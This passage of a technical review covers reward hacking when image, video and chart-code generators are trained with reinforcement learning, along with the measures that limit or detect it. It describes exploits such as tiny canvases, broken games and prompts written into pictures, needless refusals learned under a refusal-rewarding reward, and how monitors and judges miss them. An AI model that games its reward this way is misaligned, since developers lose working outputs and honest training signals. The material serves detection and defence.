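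Other recent papers agree that the penalty reduces exploitation but disagree about whether it is worth having. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) added an adaptive KL penalty to DiffusionNFT and got fewer blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high. *iADD* (2026) found that the KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but gave less diversity at the same reward, and less reward at the same diversity, than the paper's own method, which has no penalty. *DiffusionART* (2026) left the penalty out when it trained a 13-billion-parameter video model for 400 steps. It used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so its rising scores can't show whether leaving out the penalty was safe.

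### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO tries to get the protection without the slow training. It applies the KL penalty only to images whose training reward looks too good compared with two other scores, an aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each image it computes

$$U(x)=w_{\mathrm{train}}(x)-\tfrac12\big(w_{\mathrm{aes}}(x)+w_{\mathrm{IR}}(x)\big)$$

where each $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on that score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on lettering but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward gets $U=0.70$. The roughly 10% of images with the highest $U$ pay the penalty, and the rest pay nothing. Unlike the reward mixtures in the previous section, the two extra scores never enter the reward.

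GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and after 100 updates at the latest. This keeps the penalty from growing until it stops all progress. But without a fixed reference, many small changes to the policy can add up to a large one, as they can with clipping. An exploit that survives until a reset becomes part of the reference, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it. This may have happened to a small degree in the longer lettering run. Between steps 600 and 1,400, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the score on the untrained object task fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

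The third part multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by that image's distance from the most similar image in the group, measured with DINOv3 features. Because this applies only to above-average images, a bad image gets no bonus for being unusual. Diversity rose from 20.0 to 25.0, but part of this increase is expected because the diversity measure uses the same features.

He and colleagues present the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is the better test. On objects, GARDO's HPSv3 score of 9.27 is far above the 6.73 of unpenalised GRPO, but below the untrained model's 9.70 and the plain KL penalty's 10.17. GARDO learns faster, but with some loss of quality. It also needs two helper scores that don't share the training reward's blind spots. The aesthetic score did worse than chance in the earlier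 test on malformed images, which suggests that the helper scores won't catch every exploit.

### Anchoring to data instead of a model

The usual penalty looks at images the policy has made and asks how likely they were under the reference. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) argues that penalties computed on the policy's own outputs cause problems, and reverses the direction:

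$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\log p_{\mathrm{data}}(y)-\log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Only the second term depends on the policy, and reducing it makes the images in a dataset more probable under the policy. For a diffusion model, this amounts to minimizing the ordinary training loss. The method (DDRL) therefore raises the reward while continuing normal training on real or synthetic images, and never has to evaluate a reference model on unusual images.

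The two directions penalize different failures. The reversed divergence heavily penalizes a policy that stops producing some kind of image found in the data, which should help with collapsed diversity, but it only lightly penalizes one that adds a few bad images. If 10% of the outputs become exploits that never occur in the data and the rest keep their proportions, the divergence rises by only $-\log 0.9\approx 0.11$.

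The DDRL paper tests the method on large image and video models, using more than a million H100 GPU hours, and reports higher rewards, less hacking and the best results in double-blind human votes. The method needs a dataset worth imitating, and it penalizes the policy for moving far from that dataset, even to improve on it. A developer training a code-writing policy could try the same idea by mixing some supervised examples into the reinforcement learning stage.

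### Stopping early

Early stopping is the simplest limit. The developer saves checkpoints, scores them with a measure other than the training reward, and keeps the best one. This requires no change to the algorithm and saves compute, except for what the evaluations use.

No fixed number of training steps works for every reward. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compared reward methods for video models and reports the best checkpoint of each run. The best checkpoint came at step 500 with a reward called VideoAlign and at step 1,500 with the paper's own reward. The later checkpoint scored 1.83 points higher than the VideoAlign one on the benchmark VBench-2.0 and took about 3.2 times the GPU hours. Stopping both runs at step 500 would have lost part of that gain, and training both to step 1,500 would have left a worse VideoAlign model.

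*Flow-GRPO* argues that a KL penalty has a different effect from stopping early. In its training curves, the penalised runs eventually reached the same high reward as unpenalised runs and kept their image quality. Stopping early avoids the later damage but also gives up the later reward. It also can't help when exploitation starts at the same time as useful learning, and some of the missing backgrounds described earlier appeared very early in training.

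### Flattening the reward

A neural network can give two nearly identical pictures very different scores. Researchers call a picture an adversarial example when someone has changed its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change an image classifier's answer. If a reward model has the same weakness, the policy can get more reward by finding the right pattern of tiny changes, which is much easier than producing a better picture.

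Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measure this weakness as *sharpness*, the amount by which the score can drop within a small distance $\rho$ of the image. They then train on the lowest score in that neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

The approximation takes one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Suppose one image scores 0.90 but drops to 0.50 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.80 and drops only to 0.78. The flattened reward ranks the second image above the first, reversing the original order.

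The method applies the same technique to the weights of the image generator. It shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward most, computes the training gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This works without changing or retraining the reward model. Computing the extra gradients takes time, but Kim and Sim don't report how much.

They tested flattening on four methods that pass the reward's gradient directly into the generator. All four trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS as the reward, and PickScore served as an outside check. Each cell shows the score without flattening, then with it.

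| Method | HPS (trained on) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 |

AlignProp is the only method whose PickScore fell below the untrained model's, and flattening more than reversed the drop. Flattening also raised the training reward by seven points, so part of the benefit may come from easier optimisation rather than fewer exploits. The other gains are small. For DRTune, flattening only the image or only the weights slightly lowered PickScore, and the paper gives two different ImageReward results for the full method, 1.452 and 0.903.

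The evidence for the underlying theory is suggestive. During one model's training, sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67, but two quantities that both drift during training often correlate even if neither causes the other. Kim and Sim also say their human study, which had 17 raters, was too small for firm conclusions.

Flattening doesn't reliably keep the policy near its starting point. With ReFL, it left the trained model's images closer to the untrained model's, but with DRTune it left them slightly further away.

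GRPO uses the reward's scores, not its gradients, so this method would need adapting, which Kim and Sim leave to future work. One option for rendered code is to score each picture several times with slight noise added and take the lowest or average score. The noise has to stay small, because if it can blur a 3 into an 8, the flattened reward will ignore the kind of error that matters in a chart.

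### Why SVG training did better without a KL penalty

Rodriguez and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and trained without a KL penalty. In their test on a 3-billion-parameter SVG policy, the reward levelled off early with the penalty and kept rising without it. Dropping the penalty also saved the compute of running the reference model.

The task probably explains much of the difference. A target image fixes the background, the colours and the position of every shape, so a policy that drifts in any of these loses reward. The prompt "a photo of four giraffes" fits many pictures, and an object detector doesn't measure whether they are sharp, varied or pleasant to look at. The KL penalty in *Flow-GRPO* preserved qualities that the reward left out, whereas a reward based on a target image leaves out much less.

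The starting models also differ. Stable Diffusion already made good pictures, so staying close to it was useful. The supervised SVG model still drifted and looped on complex images, and reinforcement learning later roughly halved its pixel error. A penalty that kept the policy close to that model would have preserved its faults.

But the SVG experiment is weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary. It lasted only 150 steps, compared with 500 for the main image runs and 1,000 for the text runs, and the reported benefit is a higher reward, which an exploit also produces. The tiny canvas, the shrinking programs and the prompts written into pictures all occurred in the same project. The written prompts fit the explanation above, because they appeared when the policy worked from text, but the tiny canvas appeared even with a target image.

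A KL penalty might not have prevented the tiny-canvas exploit. If the reference policy uses a tiny canvas in one of every 10,000 programs, a policy that always uses one and otherwise behaves the same has a KL divergence of $\log 10{,}000\approx 9.2$ from the reference. With $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is 0.09, while the pixel reward alone ranges from −1 to 1. An exploit in code can consist of a few unusual tokens, so its penalty can be small. Over-saturated colours change the whole picture, so their penalty is probably larger.

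### Choosing a limit

A KL penalty is most useful when the starting model is good and the reward covers only part of what the developer wants, as when a text-to-image model is rewarded for passing object checks or rendering text correctly. *Flow-GRPO* tuned the penalty weight $\beta$ to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, ending with 0.04 for those two tasks and 0.01 for PickScore. Those values are a starting point for similar models, and the developer should plan for a longer run than without the penalty. If the penalty stops learning while the images are still good, GARDO's selective version is worth trying.

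When training a model to write code that reproduces a target image, a developer can reasonably start with a small penalty or none, especially if the supervised model is weak. The comparison between a small penalty and none should run as long as the real training will and use a measure that is not part of the reward. Comparing checkpoints that have reached the same reward score, as *iADD* did, prevents a slow run from looking safe only because it has learned less.

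Continuing supervised training suits developers who have plenty of good examples and worry about losing variety. Flattening is mainly for methods that use the reward's gradient. Saving and checking checkpoints takes few enough resources to do in every run.

All of these methods assume that the reward is roughly right near the starting point and goes wrong further away. If it already scores common mistakes above correct pictures, staying close doesn't help, and the developer has to change the reward. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, an exploit that the reference produced once in 1,000 attempts rose to only 2% of outputs. If the reference makes the same mistake once in ten attempts, it rises to 69%. Stopping sooner would leave fewer of these mistakes, but every step of training would still have added some. Flattening fails in the same way when the wrong picture keeps its high score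 under small changes. This probably happens with a chart that has the wrong digits if the image encoder barely registers digits.

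## Detecting exploitation while training runs

A KL penalty or a planned stopping point can limit the damage from an exploit, but neither detects one. The reward curve is not enough to detect one either, because it rises both when the pictures improve and when the policy finds a loophole. A plateau is also ambiguous, as with the DINO reward in the chart training of Liu and colleagues. The developer therefore needs measurements besides the reward, and a person has to look at some of the pictures.

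Most of the measurements should come from a fixed set of a few hundred validation inputs, with the same sampling settings at every checkpoint. Training batches contain different inputs, so a lower score on one batch may only mean that its inputs were harder.

### Splitting up the reward

If crashes earn zero and rendering earns no bonus, the average reward is a product:

$$\bar r = p\,\bar f$$

Here $p$ is the share of outputs that render and $\bar f$ is the average fidelity of those outputs. In Li and colleagues' web-page training, $p$ rose from about 40% to about 80%. If $\bar f$ had stayed at 0.6, the average reward would have doubled from 0.24 to 0.48 even though the rendered pages were no more faithful on average. The log should therefore show $p$ and $\bar f$ separately.

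*CharTide* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) made this split for a policy that writes chart code. Part of the reward came from a frozen vision-language model that answered questions about the rendered chart, and part from an encoder similarity. Both parts still rose when divided by the share of programs that ran, and the paper says this "strongly refutes the reward hacking hypothesis". It only rules out that the reward rose because fewer programs crashed. The curve would also have risen if the policy had learned to exploit the question-answering model.

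GPT-4o's rating on ChartMimic, which wasn't part of the reward, is better evidence. With the earlier correction for crashes, it rose from about 91.6 to 94.7 out of 100. The rule-based score rose only from 84.1 to 84.5.

Even $\bar f$ can be misleading, because harder charts that used to crash are included in the average once they render. Averaging only over inputs that rendered at both the supervised checkpoint and the current one avoids this.

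The log should also show each reward term before weighting, on a scale that stays fixed during training. For Visual-ERM, that means the raw severity total instead of the score relative to the worst output in the batch.

Scores that have no weight in the reward are also worth logging. The chart reward of Duan and colleagues averages scores for text, layout, style and colour. When they removed the text score from both stages of training, their 4-billion-parameter model finished with a text score of 38 instead of 85. The remaining terms did not reveal the problem. The layout score was slightly higher than before, and 97% of the model's programs still ran.

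Under GRPO, it is also useful to track how much each reward term typically varies within a group and in how many groups every sample receives the same reward. The within-group variation shows which terms are driving the policy's updates.

To monitor length, the developer needs to track the median token count, the share of outputs that reach the token limit, and the number of visible drawing elements. Token count alone doesn't show whether a longer output is a more detailed drawing or a padded one. To measure variety, the developer can sample eight outputs for the same input and average the distances between the pictures, using an encoder that isn't part of the reward. Falling variety is a warning sign when the policy works from text prompts, but it is expected when the policy copies a target image, because every good attempt should look like the target.

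Divergence from the reference model is easy to record, but it is a weak sign of exploitation. It can miss an exploit as small as the tiny canvas, and, as Wang and colleagues explain in their survey, it doesn't show whether a change in the model was an improvement.

### Choosing a held-out judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why a run needs a judge outside the reward. The researchers trained text models to answer medical and science questions, using a language model's marks against a checklist as the reward. Every 25 steps, three models from different companies marked the policy's answers to the same 300 questions.

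To get their exploitation rate, they take the checklist items that the training judge has credited since the previous checkpoint and calculate the share that all three outside models reject. On medical questions, the rate rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four main runs, so it gave no signal to stop. The same calculation would work for visual rewards made of separate items, such as a rubric or a set of questions about a chart.

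A different model can still miss exploitation if it follows the same instructions as the training judge. For the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, the outside models preferred the trained answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. A held-out visual judge should therefore get the target and a general question, such as which of two pictures is the better copy, instead of the training rubric.

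Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the checklist into the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the checklist. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the checklist. The signal's correlations with the outside models' scores were 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point fell within 100 steps of theirs. It could suit a policy that draws from text requests under a rubric, but it has no obvious equivalent when the policy copies an image, because the target is already in the prompt.

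A held-out judge can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that fooled the held-out judge too. A judge from a different model family is probably safer, and occasional human ratings are safer still.

A held-out check for interactive pages has to operate the controls. *CogEvol* (2026) trained models to write teaching pages, and one checkpoint had learned to make games that looked convincing but didn't work. It scored 18.8 on games in a test that used the controls. After the researchers added such a test to the reward, the released model scored 57.6, partly because it had been trained on this kind of test. Human testers found 25% of pages unusable before the change and 10% after, but they apparently tested only 24 and 30 pages, so the difference could be chance.

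Duan and colleagues give an example of a healthy run. They trained for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, and GPT-4o's rating rose along with the reward. After step 1,500, the rating fell only from 3.6 to 3.5.

### Looking at the highest-scoring outputs

Exploits collect among the outputs with the highest rewards, so those are the ones a person should view. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by planting exploits. They trained a text policy on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. Knowing the feature, they could track two quantities at each step $t$:

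$$G(t)=\mathrm{mean}\big(J_{\mathrm{with\ bonus}}-J_{\mathrm{without}}\big),\qquad M(t)=\frac{\text{top-scoring outputs with the feature}}{\text{all top-scoring outputs}}$$

With a bonus of 0.5, $G=0.2$ means 40% of all outputs have the feature. The researchers dated the start of the exploit to the first step where smoothed versions of both quantities passed fixed thresholds.

The policy learned the exploit in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. In five of the six runs, use of the feature then grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. A developer who looks at outputs every 200 steps could miss the whole change, so checking every 25 or 50 steps is better.

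Automatic monitors that read each step's outputs separately missed three of the six exploits. An AI agent that compared early and late checkpoints found all six, even though it had no access to the score without the bonus. Its estimates of when the exploits occurred were off by 20 steps on average. A person can make a similar comparison by viewing each top-scoring picture beside the supervised model's picture for the same input, in random order.

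About 30 pictures per check is a reasonable start. If 10% of the top-scoring outputs contain an exploit, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. At 3%, the chance drops to 60%. The pictures should come from different inputs, since rollouts for the same input often have the same faults. When someone spots a suspicious feature, a short script can count it in all the saved code and show when it began to spread.

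### What the patterns suggest

Before interpreting a change in scores, the developer should rescore a few dozen saved outputs. If these outputs score differently than before, the renderer or the judge has changed, and the new scores may not reflect any change in the policy.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and render rate rise, fidelity among rendered outputs is flat | Fewer crashes, no better pictures | Compare inputs that rendered at both checkpoints, then the spread of fidelity within groups |
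| Render rate rises, fidelity among rendered outputs falls | Harder inputs now render, or the drawings have become simpler | Compare the same inputs and count visible elements |
| Training fidelity rises, held-out score falls | The policy is exploiting the scorer | View the outputs where the two scores disagree most |
| Total reward rises, fidelity is flat or falls | An auxiliary term is paying out by itself | Recalculate the advantages without that term |
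| Training reward is flat, held-out score rises | The reward is near its maximum or scaled to each batch | Plot the unscaled score and keep training |
| Both scores are flat | Learning has finished, or most groups are tied | Count tied groups and view one, in case every rollout has the same exploit |
| Length and visible elements both fall | The length term or token limit favours leaving things out | Rescore without the length term and look for missing detail |
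| Length rises, visible elements don't | Loops, padding or hidden shapes | Delete parts of the code and see whether the picture changes |
| Variety falls on text prompts | The policy has settled on one style | View eight outputs for each of several prompts |
| Render rate falls suddenly | A software fault, or crashes that help earn reward | Rerun old programs, then compare the rewards of crashes and bad pictures |

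### A controlled study of four model sizes

Yao and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment on reward hacking in models that take images as input. In their main task, which tested safety, the policy received an image and a question and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They also used questions about charts. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each began with supervised training, and most then trained with GRPO and a KL penalty of 0.04.

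The safety experiments compared three rewards:

- **Outcome only.** On a risky question, refusing earned +3 and answering −3. On a harmless one, refusing earned −1.5 and answering +1.5. A list of phrases such as "I cannot" decided what counted as a refusal.
- **Answer-aware.** This version reduced those amounts and added a reward for using the words of a reference answer.
- **Evidence-aware.** This version also rewarded naming things on a list of the image's contents, about 19 per image, and penalised words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

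The outcome-only reward encourages an uncertain policy to refuse. If the chance that a question is risky is $q$, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $6q > 3(1-q)$, or $q > 1/3$. In the main training set, 36% of questions were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell risky questions from safe ones would maximize its expected reward by refusing everything. When the policy did answer, the reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

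The oracle, the judge that stood in for true quality, was Qwen3-VL-235B. It received the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer. In one test, it labelled each output as hacking or not, with hacking including needless refusals and generic replies. In another, it scored the supervised model's and the trained model's outputs from 0 to 10.

Let $h_i$ be 1 if the oracle labels the trained policy's output for input $i$ as hacking. Let $r_i$ and $r_i^0$ be the training rewards of the trained and supervised models' outputs, and let $s_i$ and $s_i^0$ be their quality scores. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the four measures are

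$$\mathrm{RHR}=\frac1N\sum_i h_i,\qquad \mathrm{NRFR}=\frac{\sum_i h_i\,\mathbb{1}[r_i>r_i^0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[r_i>r_i^0]}$$

$$\mathrm{ROG}=\frac1N\sum_i (s_i-s_i^0),\qquad \mathrm{WR}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i<s_i^0]$$

These are the reward hacking rate, the newly rewarded failure rate, the reward-oracle gap and the worse rate. An example with five inputs:

| Input | Reward before → after | Hacking? | Quality before → after |
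|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 → 0.9 | Yes | 6 → 3 |
| B | 0.5 → 0.8 | Yes | 5 → 4 |
| C | 0.6 → 0.7 | No | 5 → 8 |
| D | 0.7 → 0.7 | No | 7 → 7 |
| E | 0.8 → 0.6 | No | 6 → 5 |

The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.74. The hacking rate is 2/5, or 40%. Rewards rose for A, B and C, and two of those three are hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 2/3, or 67%. The reward-oracle gap, which doesn't include the reward despite its name, is −0.4. The worse rate is 3/5, or 60%.

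When the newly rewarded failure rate exceeds the hacking rate, reward gains go disproportionately to bad outputs. Yao and colleagues found this at 2B and 32B with both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards. They conclude that training created new failures, but their formula doesn't exclude inputs for which the supervised model's output was already hacking. Excluding those inputs would support that conclusion better.

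### What the study found

Hacking rates on the safety questions fell with model size and with the answer-aware reward:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Increasing model size didn't fix the outcome-only reward. At 32B, the oracle scored 54.9% of the outputs below the supervised model's, and the average change was −0.64 points. With the answer-aware reward, the average change was positive at every size, and at 32B the oracle scored 26.4% of the outputs below the supervised model's.

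Yao and colleagues treat that 26.4% as harm hidden by a good average. But two equally good models that answer differently would each lose close to half of the comparisons that aren't ties. To show harm, the share of outputs judged worse has to be compared with a baseline, such as the share for a second set of outputs from the supervised model.

On the chart questions, the format-only reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. These ratios exaggerate the contrast if the format score started low, since an accuracy that starts at 70% can't double. Accuracy gained per unit of reward is more informative. It was 0.172 for the format reward and 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that checked the answer.

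Keyword checks of visual evidence raised the hacking rate by only 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, or 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions, but did so at all four sizes. This is probably because the policy could earn the reward by listing objects without using them in its answer. On the chart questions, a vision-language judge checked the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This is weaker evidence, because the task changed along with the checker, and the judge that supplied the training reward was also the oracle.

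A separate stress test compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on 2B, 4B and 8B models. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, while DAPO is a GRPO variant with different clipping. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase, +1 for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a deduction for length.

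The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. Part of the difference between GRPO and RLOO comes from the size of the advantage. If one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward of 5 and the rest earn −1, the successful one gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO.

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, in the 2B runs, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO may look safer only because it learned less. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would help to show whether GRPO is safer, as it would for the KL penalty.

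The study's models only wrote answers about existing images, so its percentages can't be used to predict how often a policy will exploit a reward for pictures or code. The oracle came from the same model family as the policies, and its comparison prompt identified the trained model's answer, which may have biased the scores.

### Computing the measures for rendered code

The reward-oracle gap and the worse rate carry over almost unchanged. The newly rewarded failure rate needs a new definition of failure, because the original relies on refusals and generic replies.

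1. Choose about 300 validation inputs and save one output for each from the supervised checkpoint.
2. At each check, sample one output per input from the current policy and render it.
3. Count the inputs where both outputs render, only the new one does, only the old one does, or neither does. A rise in the third group is a problem even if the overall render rate improves.
4. Where both render, show the held-out judge the target and the two pictures in random order, without saying which is which, and ask for two scores. These give the reward-oracle gap and the worse rate.
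5. Score both pictures with the training reward on a fixed scale. Among those whose reward rose, calculate the share that the judge scored lower than before.

The last figure, the share of pictures that became worse among inputs whose reward rose, replaces the newly rewarded failure rate and is compared with the worse rate. Suppose both outputs render for 240 inputs and the new picture is worse for 96 of them, a worse rate of 40%. If the reward rose for 150 inputs and 75 of those pictures are worse, the share is 50%, compared with 23% for the other 90 inputs. Pictures that gained reward are then more likely to have become worse, which is the opposite of what a useful reward should produce.

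With 240 pairs, a worse rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small changes between checkpoints mean little. A reasonable rule is to pause the run when the held-out score stays clearly below its best value for two consecutive checks while training fidelity keeps rising. Checking 300 outputs every 25 steps adds an average of 12 outputs per step, a small addition to the 2,048 rollouts per step in the SVG training of Rodriguez and colleagues.

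## Testing whether a safeguard worked

Monitoring can show that a run is going wrong, but to tell whether the format reward or the render check made any difference, a developer needs to compare the run with a second one without that safeguard. Few projects that train on visual rewards have published such a comparison, and most of those comparisons measured benchmark scores rather than exploitation.

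### The render-success bonus in Visual-ERM

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to transcribe tables, using as the reward either their Visual-ERM score alone or that score plus the bonus of 1 for output that renders.

| Measure | Before training | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench, TEDS | 78.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| OmniDocBench, TEDS for structure only | 83.9 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
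| OmniDocBench, edit distance (lower is better) | 23.2 | 21.8 | 20.7 |
| OmniDocBench v1.5, TEDS | 72.7 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| OmniDocBench v1.5, TEDS for structure only | 77.2 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| OmniDocBench v1.5, edit distance (lower is better) | 26.9 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| olmOCRBench, tables | 75.3 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Average | 76.8 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the two gains comparable and attribute the extra half point to more stable training. They explain that early in training the policy sometimes wrote output that didn't render and received zero reward, but soon learned to avoid this. The explanation is plausible, but final scores don't measure how stable either run was.

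A half-point difference is also too small to show that the bonus helped. The paper gives one result per version and no measure of how much repeated runs vary. If repeated runs of the same setup had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs would differ by half a point or more about 48% of the time.

The version with the bonus did better on six of the seven measures, but those six come from two versions of one benchmark, each scoring the same outputs in three ways. On the only other benchmark, the version without the bonus did better by 0.9 points.

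The experiment also changed two things at once, because adding the bonus also meant rescaling the Visual-ERM score. Markdown tables are probably an easy case, since Markdown is much simpler than plotting code. There may have been few rendering failures for the bonus to discourage, and the bonus cancels out of the advantage whenever every rollout in a group renders.

These results don't show whether the bonus prevents exploitation, because both versions ended up better than the starting model on every measure and there was no visible exploit to prevent. A more informative test would add the bonus to a reward that makes the model worse, such as the DINO reward that lowered the average on these benchmarks to 65.3. The bonus probably wouldn't help there, since a table with wrong digits renders as easily as a correct one.

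### More charts or better charts

A benchmark score can rise because more programs run or because the charts they draw are better. Earlier sections separated these effects by dividing the score by the share of programs that ran. This works for the chart benchmark ChartMimic because a program that fails to run gets 0 on both the rule-based score and GPT-4o's rating, and the overall score is their average (*ChartMimic*, 2024).

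With $p$ for the share of programs that run and $q$ for the average score of the charts they draw, the overall score is $S=pq$. The change from one model to another then splits into two parts:

$$S_1-S_0=(p_1-p_0)\,q_0+p_1\,(q_1-q_0)$$

The first part is what the model would gain if the additional charts were as good as the old average. The second comes from the change in that average.

When the task was to reproduce a given chart, Visual-ERM training raised the share of programs that ran from 82.2% to 92.5% and the overall score from 67.7 to 79.5. The average score of the charts that ran was therefore about 82.4 before training and 85.9 afterwards. The additional charts account for 0.103 × 82.4, or 8.5 of the 11.8 points gained. The same calculation works for the other chart policies that Liu and colleagues trained:

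| Starting model | Reward | Programs that ran | Overall score | Score of charts that ran | Gain from more charts | Gain from better charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | None | 82.2% | 67.7 | 82.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | DINO | 90.8% | 76.5 | 84.3 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Visual-ERM | 92.5% | 79.5 | 85.9 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| VinciCoder-8B-SFT | None | 86.2% | 72.9 | 84.6 | – | – |
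| VinciCoder-8B-SFT | DINO | 90.8% | 77.7 | 85.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| VinciCoder-8B-SFT | Visual-ERM | 94.3% | 83.2 | 88.2 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

With either reward, at least two thirds of the gain came from more charts running. The VinciCoder results are the better evidence that Visual-ERM also improves fidelity, because among charts that ran, the policy trained with Visual-ERM scored 2.7 points higher than the one trained with DINO. The difference was 1.7 points for the other starting model.

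Reducing crashes adds less to a model's score when few of its programs crashed to begin with. Ma and colleagues began reinforcement learning with a model whose programs ran 93.2% of the time, and by the end 96.5% ran. By the same calculation, that increase accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points their model gained on ChartMimic.

### Comparing the same charts

The division compares two different sets of charts, which can distort the result, as an experiment in *MM-ReCoder* shows. Qwen3-VL-8B revised its own charts without further training. The share that ran rose from 74.8% to 85.5%, and the rule-based score rose from 65.1 to 66.6. Dividing the score by the share that ran gives 87.0 before revision and 77.9 afterwards, an apparent drop of 9.1 points. But among charts that ran both times, the score fell by only 1.0 point. Most of the apparent drop came from low-scoring charts that had previously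 crashed.

So the table above probably understates how much training improved the charts that already ran. If all of those charts still ran after Visual-ERM training and the newly running ones averaged 70, the old charts would have improved from 82.4 to 87.9 instead of 85.9.

Readers can also check how a paper scored programs that failed to run. If these score zero, neither ChartMimic score can exceed the percentage of programs that ran. *Who Leads Now?* (2026), which introduces another chart-to-code model, reports that 48.3% of GLM-4.6V's programs ran but lists a rule-based score of 73.0, which would be impossible if failed programs scored zero. The scores from Liu and colleagues stay within this limit.

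Papers can report different scores even for the same model. *MM-ReCoder* reports a rule-based score of 77.4 for ChartCoder, while Ma and colleagues report 72.5, corrected to account for whether the code ran. This 4.9-point difference in scoring is larger than most of the effects in this section.

The benchmark Plot2Code originally averaged its text and quality scores only over charts whose code ran. *ChartCoder* (2025) points out that this favours a model that can draw only simple charts. Both *ChartCoder* and Zheng and colleagues' *CharTide* recalculated the scores over all charts. Because the original scores already leave out programs that failed, dividing one by the share of programs that ran would inflate it.

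### A design that could show an effect

To test a format reward and a render bonus, a developer needs to train the model four ways: with neither, with each alone, and with both. Comparing only the first and last can't show which one helped. The prompt, the scaling of the fidelity score and the KL penalty should stay the same in all four.

**Repeated training runs.** Sampling several outputs from one trained model doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the safeguard changes the score by $d$, an 80% chance of detecting the change takes roughly

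$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. With $s=0.5$, a half-point effect takes 16 runs per version and a one-point effect about four. Half a point on a benchmark is rarely worth that much compute. Measuring the exploit directly is a better use of it, because a safeguard that works should have a large effect on how often the exploit occurs.

Every version being compared should get the same number of training rollouts. The developer should also compare each version's best checkpoint, since one may peak earlier than another. *MM-ReCoder* uses a two-stage method that makes two passes over the data, so it also tests a one-stage version trained for two passes. The one-stage version's final score dropped from 83.9 after one pass to 81.8 after two, so comparing only the two-pass results would have made the two-stage method look better than it was.

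The results should separately report the share of valid outputs, the fidelity of outputs that are valid under both versions, a held-out judge's ratings, and a measure of exploitation, such as the newly rewarded failure rate adapted for pictures. A single overall score mixes these together.

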